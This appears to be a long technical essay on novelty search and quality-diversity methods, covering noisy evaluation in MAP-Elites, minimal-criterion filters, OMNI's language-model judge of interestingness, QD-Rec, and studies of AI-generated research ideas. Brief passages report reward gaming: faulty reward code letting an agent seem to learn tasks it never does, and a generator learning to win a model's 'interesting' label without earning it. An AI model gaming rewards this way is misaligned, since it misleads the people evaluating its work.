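- Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added random errors to fitness and descriptors in a mathematical test problem, a simulated arm and a six-legged robot. Fewer than 20 per cent of the elites from MAP-Elites were in the right cell. The grids had about 10,000 cells, so some of the others may have belonged only a cell or two away.
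- *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested a four-legged robot that had to reach different places. When the researchers repeated each trial 50 times, MAP-Elites lost up to 80 per cent of both its coverage and its QD-score.
- Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, used a similar task with 1,024 cells and fitness values scaled from 0 to 1. The corrected QD-score of MAP-Elites was 118. Their own method, which adjusts solutions until they land reliably in their cells, scored 766 with about the same number of trials.

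In the walking tasks, the noise came from small differences in the robot's starting posture and speed, not from faulty sensors. The robot did walk that well, but only from one starting posture and speed.

Luck can also make the wrong algorithm look best. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than a rival method on one hopping task, but its solutions performed worse than the archive had recorded when the researchers watched them. On a two-legged walker, Flageat and Cully found that filling the grid with random controllers gave a better corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites (p < 0.01). MAP-Elites keeps testing variations on its best solutions, which gives it many chances to record a lucky score.

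*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports that the algorithms had higher QD-scores on a four-legged robot when its starting posture varied than when it was fixed, and suggests that this noise helped exploration. But the comparison used uncorrected scores, so luck may account for some of the difference.

Even when users know each controller's average fitness accurately, they still have to choose between controllers. Flageat and colleagues point out that a fast controller may fall more often than a slow one. The fast one may still have the higher average fitness, but a user who needs the robot to stay upright would prefer the slow one.

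### The cost of strict testing

The obvious remedy is to test every candidate several times before storing it. Averaging N trials divides the standard deviation of the score by √N. In the earlier example, 50 trials per candidate would cut the standard deviation from 10 to 1.4. The best of the 100 near-copies would then record about 53.5, and the controller with a true average of 60 would almost certainly replace it. However, the search would need 50 times as many trials, or could try only one fiftieth as many candidates.

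Strict testing can also discard solutions worth keeping. Flageat and Cully compared methods given the same number of trials per generation. With the smallest allowance, 256 trials, repeated testing gave worse corrected results than ordinary MAP-Elites on some tasks and about the same on others. They suggest that repeated testing keeps only solutions that are reliable from the start, which early walkers rarely are. A robot that usually falls over after three good steps may still have descendants that stay up.

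This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the method with repeated tests also tried fewer candidates. The total number of trials also matters. Grillotti and colleagues allowed about 430 million trials on the four-legged robot, and testing each candidate 32 times raised the corrected QD-score from 118 to 307. With that many trials, the gain from better measurement outweighed any harm from losing fragile stepping stones.

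A compromise is to admit solutions after one or two trials and retest them later. Flageat and Cully retested the whole archive in every generation, and on the four-legged robot, the hardest of their four tasks, this beat every method that did not (p < 0.0005). Retesting a large archive takes many trials, however. Flageat and colleagues instead use a quarter of each generation's trials to retest a random selection of elites, favouring those ranked highest in their cells. This method matched the best alternative on every task and beat all the others on the four-legged robot (p < 0.001). Under both schemes, a fragile solution can produce offspring for some time before retesting shows how fragile it is.

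### Why nobody can pick out the stepping stones

Retesting works because a solution already has an average fitness, and more trials estimate it more accurately. But they can't show whether the solution is a stepping stone, because that depends on which mutations occur, which offspring survive and what the search is meant to find. The robot at the bend is a stepping stone to the goal, but it would be useless if the goal were at the end of the cul-de-sac.

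The record of a finished run only partly shows which unusual behaviours were useful. Researchers can trace a good solution back through its ancestors, as Mouret and Clune did with their elites. This shows which stepping stones the search used, but not whether it needed them, because a different lineage might have led to the same solution. It also shows nothing about solutions that the program discarded before they had offspring.

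A rule that discards useless behaviour will therefore discard some stepping stones too, and the losses compound along a path. Suppose a filter keeps four out of five stepping stones, and reaching the goal takes six of them in a row. If the errors are independent, the whole path survives with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. With five separate routes of the same length, the chance that at least one survives rises to about 78 per cent. Filtering is therefore most dangerous on problems with only one narrow route to the goal, which are also the problems where following fitness is most likely to fail.

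Keeping everything also wastes trials. In the open maze, novelty search had no filter, so it used its trials on robots that wandered off across empty ground. Any of them might have been a stepping stone to something, and the program had no basis for ranking a robot that had just turned a difficult corner above them.

Human judgement is one possible guide. The Picbreeder players kept images that interested them, and some of those images led to the skull. But people also miss the value of new things. Several publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, and IBM executives saw early personal computers as toys. Such stories are a biased sample, since people rarely retell the rejections that were correct. They show that experienced judges can be wrong, but not how often, which a filter's designer would need to know.

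Lehman and Stanley suggest a less demanding test, modelled on nature, where an organism can live in any way as long as it reproduces. Under a minimal criterion, a solution must meet some basic condition before its novelty counts, but it does not have to be good. In the open maze, the condition might be that the robot stays inside the original walls. That would remove the endless wandering and keep the robot at the bend, but the experimenter has to know that no useful route leads outside.

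## Rules that filter novelty for value

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley built this idea into an algorithm called minimal criteria novelty search. A candidate that fails to meet the minimal criteria cannot become a parent, however unusual its behaviour. Those that pass are ranked only by novelty, so a robot that barely passes but stops somewhere new outranks a much better robot that does something familiar.

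Some later filters count only novelty that an observer can learn from, and others use a language model to judge what is worth trying. All of these filters rely on a judgement of value, but they differ in who or what makes it and when during the search.

### A test that every parent must pass

Lehman and Stanley tried the minimal criterion in two mazes, where it produced solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by fitness. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) report this result in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* and list the method's drawbacks. The experimenter has to know the problem well to choose a criterion, and a badly chosen one can rule out whole types of solution. If the criterion is too strict, most mutations of a passing candidate fail it, which wastes trials. If no candidate in the first population passes, the program has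 no basis for choosing parents and the search is effectively random. The experimenter may then have to run a separate search without the criterion to evolve a genome that meets it, and start from that genome.

Gomes and colleagues studied a task where this is a real danger. Five simulated robots share a charging station that holds one robot at a time, and a robot that runs out of energy stops for good. Fitness depends mainly on how many robots are still running at the end, with a little credit for their average energy. Only about 1 per cent of random controllers keep even one robot running to the end in any of ten trials. In an earlier version of the task, fixed fitness thresholds of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale that runs to about 1, were too high for the search to start, and its best solutions averaged 0.065. A threshold of 0.03 let the search start, but the results were slightly worse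 than with no threshold.

Their progressive version starts the threshold at the lowest possible fitness, so that every candidate passes, and then raises it:

new threshold = old threshold + S × max(0, v − old threshold)

Here v is the fitness at a chosen percentile of the current population, usually the median, and S controls how quickly the threshold follows it. If the threshold is 0.2, the median is 0.4 and S is 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.25. If the median then drops to 0.1, the threshold stays at 0.25, because it can never fall. Candidates at or above the threshold keep their novelty scores, and the rest score zero.

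Whether this helped on the charging task depended on the descriptor. When the descriptor recorded only the number of survivors and their average energy, novelty search worked well on its own, and its best controllers kept four or five robots running. Adding the robots' average speed and their distance from the station made novelty search significantly worse (p < 0.01). Robots can vary their speed and position in many ways while their batteries run down, so the search found plenty of novelty in behaviours that left at most one survivor. With this larger descriptor, the rising threshold led to significantly fitter controllers over 30 runs (p < 0.01), without narrowing the range of behaviour found. However, a simple weighted sum of novelty and fitness also solved the problem.

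The same researchers later reported a clearer advantage in *PMCNS* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2014), where the rising threshold beat selection by fitness, plain novelty search and the weighted sum on two tasks for groups of robots. But it did poorly in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015), which compared several methods in six mazes, with 30 runs in each. The threshold produced more robots that could solve the mazes than plain novelty search did, but was no more likely to find a solution in a given run. It did better than novelty search in the two less deceptive mazes and worse in the two highly deceptive ones. The most successful methods were a weighted sum that counted novelty and fitness equally, and Pareto ranking on the two scores.

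Because the rising threshold is based on fitness, it brings back the problem of deception that novelty search was meant to avoid, as the maze with the cul-de-sac shows. Suppose more than half the population has settled at the end of the cul-de-sac, where fitness is 260, and S is 0.25. Over three generations, the threshold rises from 0 to 65, then about 114, then about 150. A robot at the bend on the open route has a fitness of 120, so it now scores zero, however novel it is.

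A hand-written test, such as staying inside the original walls, avoids this trap if the experimenter chooses it well. It also takes less judgement than a fitness function, because it only has to rule out hopeless candidates, not rank the rest. But the experimenter still has to decide what counts as hopeless before the search has found anything. In the progressive version, the fitness function determines this instead.

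*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* is inspired by nature, where the single constraint of surviving to reproduce has produced both complexity and diversity without any measure of novelty. Organisms that failed to reproduce left no descendants, so nobody had to decide that survival was valuable, but in a computer program the programmer has to write the rule for what counts as surviving.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

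A more general filter excludes novelty that an observer can't learn from. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define an open-ended system as one that produces a sequence of artifacts that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Artifacts can be anything the system makes, such as a design, a program or a way of playing a game. They describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion.

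The observer looks at the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than the ones before it. The system is learnable if

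for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Seeing more of the sequence always makes any given later artifact easier to predict. For example, an observer who has seen 10 artifacts might have an expected error of 3 on the 20th and 5 on the 40th. That increase is a sign of novelty. If the expected error on the 40th drops to 2 once the observer has seen 30 artifacts, the drop is a sign of learnability.

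The two conditions together exclude the noisy television from the previous section. Suppose the screen shows random digits from 0 to 9. The observer eventually learns that each digit has a probability of 0.1 and can do no better. The error for every future digit is then 2.3, if error is measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the digit that appeared. Later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the system is no longer novel. Now suppose somebody keeps switching to channels with new and unrelated patterns of noise. Each switch may bring novelty, but the observer cannot use the old channels to predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

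Taken literally, the conditions require every extra artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single irrelevant artifact disqualifies the whole sequence. Few real systems could meet them, and Hughes and colleagues apply the definition more loosely in their own examples. They call AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, open-ended over a period of about a month, because it kept gaining abilities that a human observer would find new but the novelty began to level off after that much training.

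The result also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and instructive, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might understand them all and find nothing new. The observer's memory also matters. Someone reading increasingly complex encyclopedia articles eventually starts to forget the early ones, and an article on the chain rule is harder to follow after forgetting what a derivative is. An AI system with a better memory might go on learning from a sequence that people could no longer follow. Hughes and colleagues conclude that, for safety, human observers should take priority.

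The definition does not mention value or interest. Hughes and colleagues account for them through the observer's choice of error measure, which reflects the features the observer has decided are useful to learn about. A series of ever quieter aircraft may count as repetitive if an engineer measures error only in predicting speed, but could count as novel if the measure includes noise. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the measure without knowing anything about the system, so that the observer can't adjust it to get the desired answer. But the observer must then decide what matters before seeing what the system can do.

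One practical substitute that a program can calculate during the search is learning progress, the recent change in how often an agent succeeds at a task. This measures what the agent is learning to do rather than what an observer is learning to predict, but it excludes much the same things. Learning progress is zero for both impossible and mastered tasks, because the agent's success rate stays at 0% or 100%.

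In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tested this filter in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring ones that only changed a number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 4 tasks, while one that mostly practised the tasks with the highest learning progress learned 55.

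However, the second agent learned only 9 of the 15 interesting tasks. Collecting seven pieces of wood and collecting eight are both learnable, so the agent kept practising variations of what it could already do. Selecting tasks for learnability excludes noise but not trivial differences like these. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different patterns.

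### A language model's judgement of what is worth trying

OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", adds a language model to filter out trivial tasks. Zhang and colleagues reason that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on enough of their writing should have learned the difference. The prompt describes the game, lists the tasks the agent already does well and gives a few examples of how to choose interesting tasks. The model then labels each remaining task as interesting or boring.

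The program first gives every task a weight based on learning progress, then multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001. Suppose a boring task has a weight of 0.5 and an interesting one has a weight of 0.1. The boring task's weight falls to 0.0005, so if these were the only two tasks, the agent would practise the interesting one 99.5 per cent of the time. An interesting task that the agent cannot yet learn still gets almost no practice, because its learning-progress weight is low.

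Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times in Crafter, in a simple grid world called BabyAI and in a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

| Setting | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

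In Crafter, at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OMNI's agent learned were boring, so it learned more boring tasks than the agent guided by learning progress alone, even though it hardly practised them. This suggests that the language model steered the agent towards skills that carried over to many other tasks.

The Crafter experiment is a limited test of taste, because Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The language model only had to recognise repetition, and it did this almost as well as a filter that was given the right answers. It also succeeded when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks under different names. But every boring task was a variation on one that the researchers already valued, so the experiment did not test whether the model could recognise the value of a strange task that people would dismiss, which is often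 necessary for finding a stepping stone.

The kitchen has no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten steps in sequence and were usually too hard. OMNI's lead therefore shows that GPT-4 proposed better tasks for a beginner than a random generator did, but not how much of the benefit came from the tasks being more interesting and how much from their being easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent only on tasks from its own run, so the agents did not all take the same test.

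In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, the language model also writes the code for whole simulated environments, such as an obstacle course, including the reward for success. Tasks are no longer limited to a ready-made kitchen, but the same model creates each task, judges whether it is worthwhile and defines success. If the reward code is faulty, the agent can appear to learn a task that it never performs.

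With these methods, the experimenter no longer has to write a formula for interest. The judgement comes from the model's training data and from the prompt, where the experimenter still describes what kind of difference to look for. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to develop faults once a search optimises against it. For example, if they trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model labels interesting, the generator might learn to produce tasks that get the label but aren't interesting. They suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback, which would return part of the judgement to people.

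### Separate questions about novelty and quality

A language model can also judge finished work. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, which Herbie Bradley and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses language models to write variations on a text, rate their quality (the fitness) and assess how they differ (the descriptor). People still choose the ways in which the texts should vary. In creative writing, the method filled more of the chosen range with high-quality texts than methods that did not aim for diversity, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements.

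*QD-Rec*, a method from Sakana AI, assesses whether something is new separately from whether it is better. It recommends items from a fixed pool and gives a written reason for each. In one test, it had to suggest which of 6,332 American companies Walt Disney might buy and why. Someone making such a decision may want to compare several different arguments instead of reading one ranked list.

A language model writes each recommendation, and a judge, which is another language model in most of the tests, scores it from 0 to 10. The program then decides whether to store it:

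1. The judge sees the new recommendation and its three nearest neighbours in the archive, and decides whether it is novel. If it is, the program stores it immediately.
2. If it is not novel, the judge compares it with its single nearest neighbour and picks the stronger of the two. The program shows them in random order, without their scores and without indicating which is newer. The winner keeps the place in the archive.

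The program does not tell the judge which recommendation is newer, so the judge cannot favour one for its novelty when comparing quality. This is a sensible precaution, because a judge that assessed novelty and quality together might let a fresh idea make up for a weak argument. The program also makes one fewer comparison whenever a recommendation is novel.

But a novel recommendation does not have to be good to enter the archive. It is stored even with a score of 1 if the judge considers it novel, while one that scores 9 is discarded if it resembles a slightly better one. This is the empty-cell rule of MAP-Elites, with a language model deciding which cells are empty. For Disney, the stored recommendations averaged only 2.91 out of 10, even with the best version of the method. A minimum score would keep out the weakest recommendations, but it would also bring back the problems of a minimal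 criterion, since a poor early argument may lead to a good one.

The experiments compared three versions of the method on the same two questions, running each version five times with 1,000 recommendations per run. The first version picked companies at random and wrote each reason from scratch. The second also picked at random but showed the writing model three earlier reasons to adapt or combine. The full version chose companies with a bandit algorithm, which uses past scores to estimate which items are promising and, in this case, also favours items unlike those already stored. The table gives average results for Disney and for a reader of children's books. The reader's own ratings, from 1 to 5, replaced the judge's scores.

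| Version | Disney: average score | Disney: recommendations stored | Reader: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, reasons from scratch | 2.40 | 85 | 4.17 |
| Random items, reasons built on earlier ones | 2.51 | 135 | 4.15 |
| Full version | 2.91 | 214 | 4.15 |

The full version stored more and better recommendations for Disney. But every version used the same rule for storing them, so the improvement cannot come from judging novelty and quality separately. Most of it came from a better choice of which companies to try, based on the judge's earlier scores. So quality had its main influence before the program checked whether a recommendation was new. Testing whether the separation itself helps would require a comparison with a judge that decides on novelty and quality together.

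The full version did not improve the reader's ratings. This is weak evidence against the method, because the pool contained only books the reader had already rated and the averages started high. The ratings were also for the books themselves, so a better-argued reason could not raise them. Still, the clear gains in quality appeared only in scores from a language model. The model that wrote the recommendations came from a different family than the judge, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own style. But the same scores guided the search and measured its success, so an unsound reason that the judge scored highly would have counted as an improvement in both the search and the evaluation.

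## Whether novelty scores predict usefulness

QD-Rec's test for whether a recommendation is new does not depend on whether it is good. New recommendations may still tend to be better or worse than familiar ones. The claim that novelty is separate from usefulness can mean that the novelty formula does not include usefulness, or that the two are uncorrelated in some sample of candidates. It can also be a claim about how usefulness changes when a search maximises novelty. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

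### Formula, sample and maximum

A novelty score has no term for fitness or safety. It can still correlate with qualities it doesn't measure, as it did with progress in Lehman and Stanley's enclosed maze.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how novelty and usefulness are related in a particular set of candidates. It runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the more novel candidates tend to be more useful, negative if they tend to be less useful, and close to 0 if there is neither tendency. Descriptor–quality alignment describes much the same relation across a whole behaviour space.

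A search changes the sample as it goes. By breeding from the most novel candidates, it soon reaches scores that were rare or absent at the start. Suppose someone rates ten ideas for novelty and usefulness:

| Novelty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Novelty and usefulness are correlated across all ten ideas (r = 0.77), but not among the four most novel (r = 0). Average usefulness is 2.5 for the four least novel ideas and 5.5 for both the next two and the top four, so rewarding novelty beyond about 5 gains nothing. The averages are better evidence of this than the drop in r, because a correlation normally weakens over any narrow range of the data.

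Usefulness can also fall at the highest novelty scores. Suppose a sentence can gain up to 5 points of novelty from a fresh image and any number of points from scrambled grammar. Good writers rarely scramble their grammar, so a high score in their work usually indicates a fresh image. A program rewarded only for novelty would gain the 5 points and then scramble the grammar to gain more. Something similar happened in Lehman and Stanley's open maze, where robots could gain novelty by driving across empty ground.

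### Research ideas on paper

The largest comparisons of novelty with value come from research proposals. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural-language processing to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. For each proposal, a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. The program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those.

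A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to pick out the AI proposals did no better than chance. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced each idea. They scored the AI ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas at 4.84 (p < 0.01). The AI ideas scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but neither difference was statistically significant. The human writers were probably not at their best, since on average they ranked their proposals in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas.

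Si and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores. In their sample, judged novelty had a modest correlation with expected effectiveness (0.357) and almost none with feasibility (−0.073). Differences in novelty accounted for roughly 13 per cent of the variation in expected effectiveness (0.357 squared is about 0.13).

Even that may overstate the link, because the same reviewer filled in both scores on the same form, and a general liking for an idea could have raised both. Novelty also had a correlation of 0.725 with the overall score, which suggests that reviewers gave it a lot of weight when judging ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When half of the reviewers' scores were used to separate the best quarter of ideas from the worst, the other half's scores matched 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

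### The same ideas after the experiments

A reviewer's guess about whether an idea will work is a poor substitute for testing it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned their ideas. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and spent an average of 103 hours each before writing a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or humans.

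| | Novelty before | Novelty after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores (p = 0.025 for novelty and 0.003 for effectiveness), and the AI ideas lost their lead on both measures. The human ideas then scored higher, but the difference was not significant when each idea was counted once. So the ideas that had first been rated more novel were no more effective in practice.

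Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the written reviews. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and asked whether it would be exciting if it did. Afterwards they could see, for example, that an elaborate scheme for empathetic answers did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy. The experiments also revealed missing comparisons and high running costs that almost no reviewer had noticed in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others had promised evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

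The drop in novelty scores is odd, because an experiment does not make a method less new. Perhaps reviewers recognised a familiar technique more easily once they could see the working version. Either way, novelty scores from human judges also contain error, and carrying out the idea can change them.

The follow-up does not directly show whether early novelty predicts later effectiveness, because Si and colleagues report only how well each score predicted its own later value. For the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.02 for novelty and 0.17 for effectiveness, and for the human ideas it was −0.08 and 0.02. These figures are imprecise. With 24 AI ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one between about −0.25 and 0.54. But if expected effectiveness was such a poor guide to actual effectiveness, its correlation with novelty in the earlier study is weak evidence about whether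 novel ideas work. Si and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the missing correlation, although 43 projects are too few to settle whether novelty predicts effectiveness.

The results also come from a single type of research and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. They may reflect what that model could not foresee more than they reflect novel ideas in general.

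### Unusual wording and creative wording

The novelty scores in those experiments were opinions. N-gram novelty is closer to the score in novelty search, because a program computes it by comparing a text with a stored collection. An n-gram is n consecutive words, and a text is novel by this measure if many of its n-grams do not occur in the collection. Researchers first used it to check whether language models were copying their training data, and more recently to measure creativity.

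*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares n-gram novelty with the judgement of expert writers, who closely read human and AI text and made 8,618 annotations. They marked whether each expression was novel, made sense and suited its context. The experts were more likely to judge an expression creative if its n-gram novelty was higher, but they judged only about 9 per cent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative.

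These two findings are compatible because creative expressions are rare. In a set of 1,000 expressions, for example, the top quarter holds 250, of which about 23 are creative. If 30 of the other 750 are also creative, the rate is about 9 per cent in the top quarter and 4 per cent in the rest. An editor looking for creative expressions would do well to start with the top quarter, but most of the expressions there would not be creative.

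Higher n-gram novelty went with lower pragmaticality in text from open-source language models, but not in human text. Nobody had trained the models to raise their novelty scores, so the result does not show what such training would do. It does give a reason to expect trouble, because much of a model's extra novelty may come from phrases that do not fit, like the scrambled grammar in the earlier example. A positive correlation found in human writing would not reveal this problem.

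On a dataset unlike the one in the main study, a language model's novelty ratings agreed with expert preferences better than n-gram novelty did. This may be because the model's ratings also reflect whether a phrase works. If so, they would predict value better because they partly measure it.

### Training models for diversity and quality together

If novelty alone is a poor guide, the obvious fix is to reward quality too. Language models are a good place to try this, because the usual training for quality tends to make their answers more alike. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models in *NoveltyBench* and found that all gave much less varied answers than human writers did. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

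*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how the benchmark samples several answers to the same request and counts how many are distinct. One request is to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. A model that always answers 14 scores 1 for distinctness. An answer of 37 would raise the count even though the die has no such number, so the benchmark needs a separate score for quality. The quality score is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p. If p is 0.8, the chance that the user sees the fifth answer is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so good answers count for less when they come later.

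Mathematics is a stricter test because a program can check the answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards diversity and quality together. It compares DARLING with a standard method, GRPO, on four sets of competition problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, DARLING was ahead by 3.51 percentage points on a model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.90 on one with 14 billion. With 128 attempts, it was ahead by 7.62 and 10.16 points. The gains were largest on the hardest set.

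The paper treats the score for 128 attempts as a measure of diversity, but the measure is very selective because different wrong answers do not raise it. The result shows that variety can help a model find right answers, and that training for both variety and correctness does not have to reduce accuracy. It doesn't establish that variety by itself predicts accuracy.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive a rule for combining the two. They measure diversity by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many answers. Their problem is to

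maximise H(π) subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

where π is the model, H(π) is its entropy, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, E is the average over the model's answers, and R is the average reward that ordinary training achieves. The solution is

π(y | x) = exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is large enough to meet the reward requirement. Ordinary training from human feedback leads to a similar formula, but it also weights each answer by how likely it was under the original model. If two answers are equally good but the original model gave one of them nine times as often, ordinary training preserves that ratio, while the new formula makes the two answers equally likely.

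The reward requirement matters because bad answers far outnumber good ones. Suppose there are two good answers with a reward of 1 and 1,000 bad ones with a reward of 0. If λ is 3, each good answer is about 20 times as likely as each bad one, but the bad ones together have 96 per cent of the probability. Getting good answers 90 per cent of the time requires a λ of about 8.4.

Pan and colleagues first trained four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to answer general requests. On all four, diversity was higher than with ordinary training, and quality, as scored by GPT-4o, was no lower. On the smallest Qwen model, diversity rose from 40.4 to 42.9 and quality from 6.30 to 6.54. On the largest model, diversity rose from 38.0 to 39.2, while the change in quality, from 7.80 to 7.84, was no bigger than the variation between runs. A variant that also kept the model close to its original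 behaviour raised the largest model's diversity slightly further, to 39.7, but lowered its quality to 7.31.

When Pan and colleagues then used the method to train a model on 12,000 mathematics problems, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply. The formula had set a minimum average reward, but the training procedure only weighed reward against entropy. When the reward signal was zero, the model could still improve its training score by making its answers more varied, which made bad answers worse. Pan and colleagues fixed this by counting entropy only on data where the answers were correct, which made training much more stable. The resulting model did about as well as an ordinarily trained one when each had a single attempt, and better than it as the number of attempts grew, especially on hard problems.

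This is the most direct evidence here of what happens when a program maximises a diversity measure. The same measure was associated with better results when applied to correct answers and worse results when applied to everything. However, Pan and colleagues describe the failure without giving figures, so it is hard to say how much optimisation pressure caused it.

### Judging which proposals are worthwhile

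In mathematics, a checker can be used to decide which answers deserve credit for being different, but no such checker exists for research proposals. A search for new research directions would have to rely on people or a language model to judge what is worthwhile, much as OMNI relied on a model to judge what is interesting.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models could do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

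At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. After discussion, the preferences they were strongly confident about matched 68 per cent of the time. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time.

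The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce between about 40 and 60 per cent agreement, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only slightly. It also needed a lot of computation to do so, and agreed 48 per cent of the time when set to low effort.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs that shared a question. An archive that used such a judge would probably fill up with proposals that stuck closely to the prompt.

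A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. This is a good reason not to treat 77 per cent as the limit of human judgement. The objection also applies to the labels, which record what researchers preferred after a short discussion, not which projects succeeded. Given the findings of *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, even a model that matched those preferences perfectly would still need to be tested against how projects turn out.

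Models and people may also weigh novelty differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews focused on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews did. Replacing expert reviewers with models could therefore change which new ideas pass review, even if both gave the same average scores.

### From text to behaviour archives

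A low success rate is less of a problem for robots and simulated creatures than for written research proposals, because candidates can be tested faster. If one unusual candidate in 11 is worth having, finding one takes about 11 trials on average. That is a few seconds of computing for a simulated walker, but 1,100 hours of skilled work for research projects that take 100 hours each. MAP-Elites can reasonably keep any solution that fills an empty cell because a trial has already measured its fitness, whereas nobody knows how effective a proposal is until somebody has carried it out.

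Physical limits also help novelty scores predict usefulness. A walking robot has to stay upright for a while to reach most new places, whereas a program can produce a new string of words with no skill. The results on wording therefore probably understate how well novelty works in a closed maze. They are a better guide to program search, where a program can also differ from earlier ones in endless pointless ways.

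None of these experiments on text measured later usefulness. The experts judged each expression as it stood, and the reviewers scored each project once it was finished. Some of the unusual but uncreative expressions, or some of the failed projects, could still lead to something valuable. The findings are therefore evidence against treating a high novelty score as a recommendation, but they provide little evidence about whether the score is useful for finding stepping stones.

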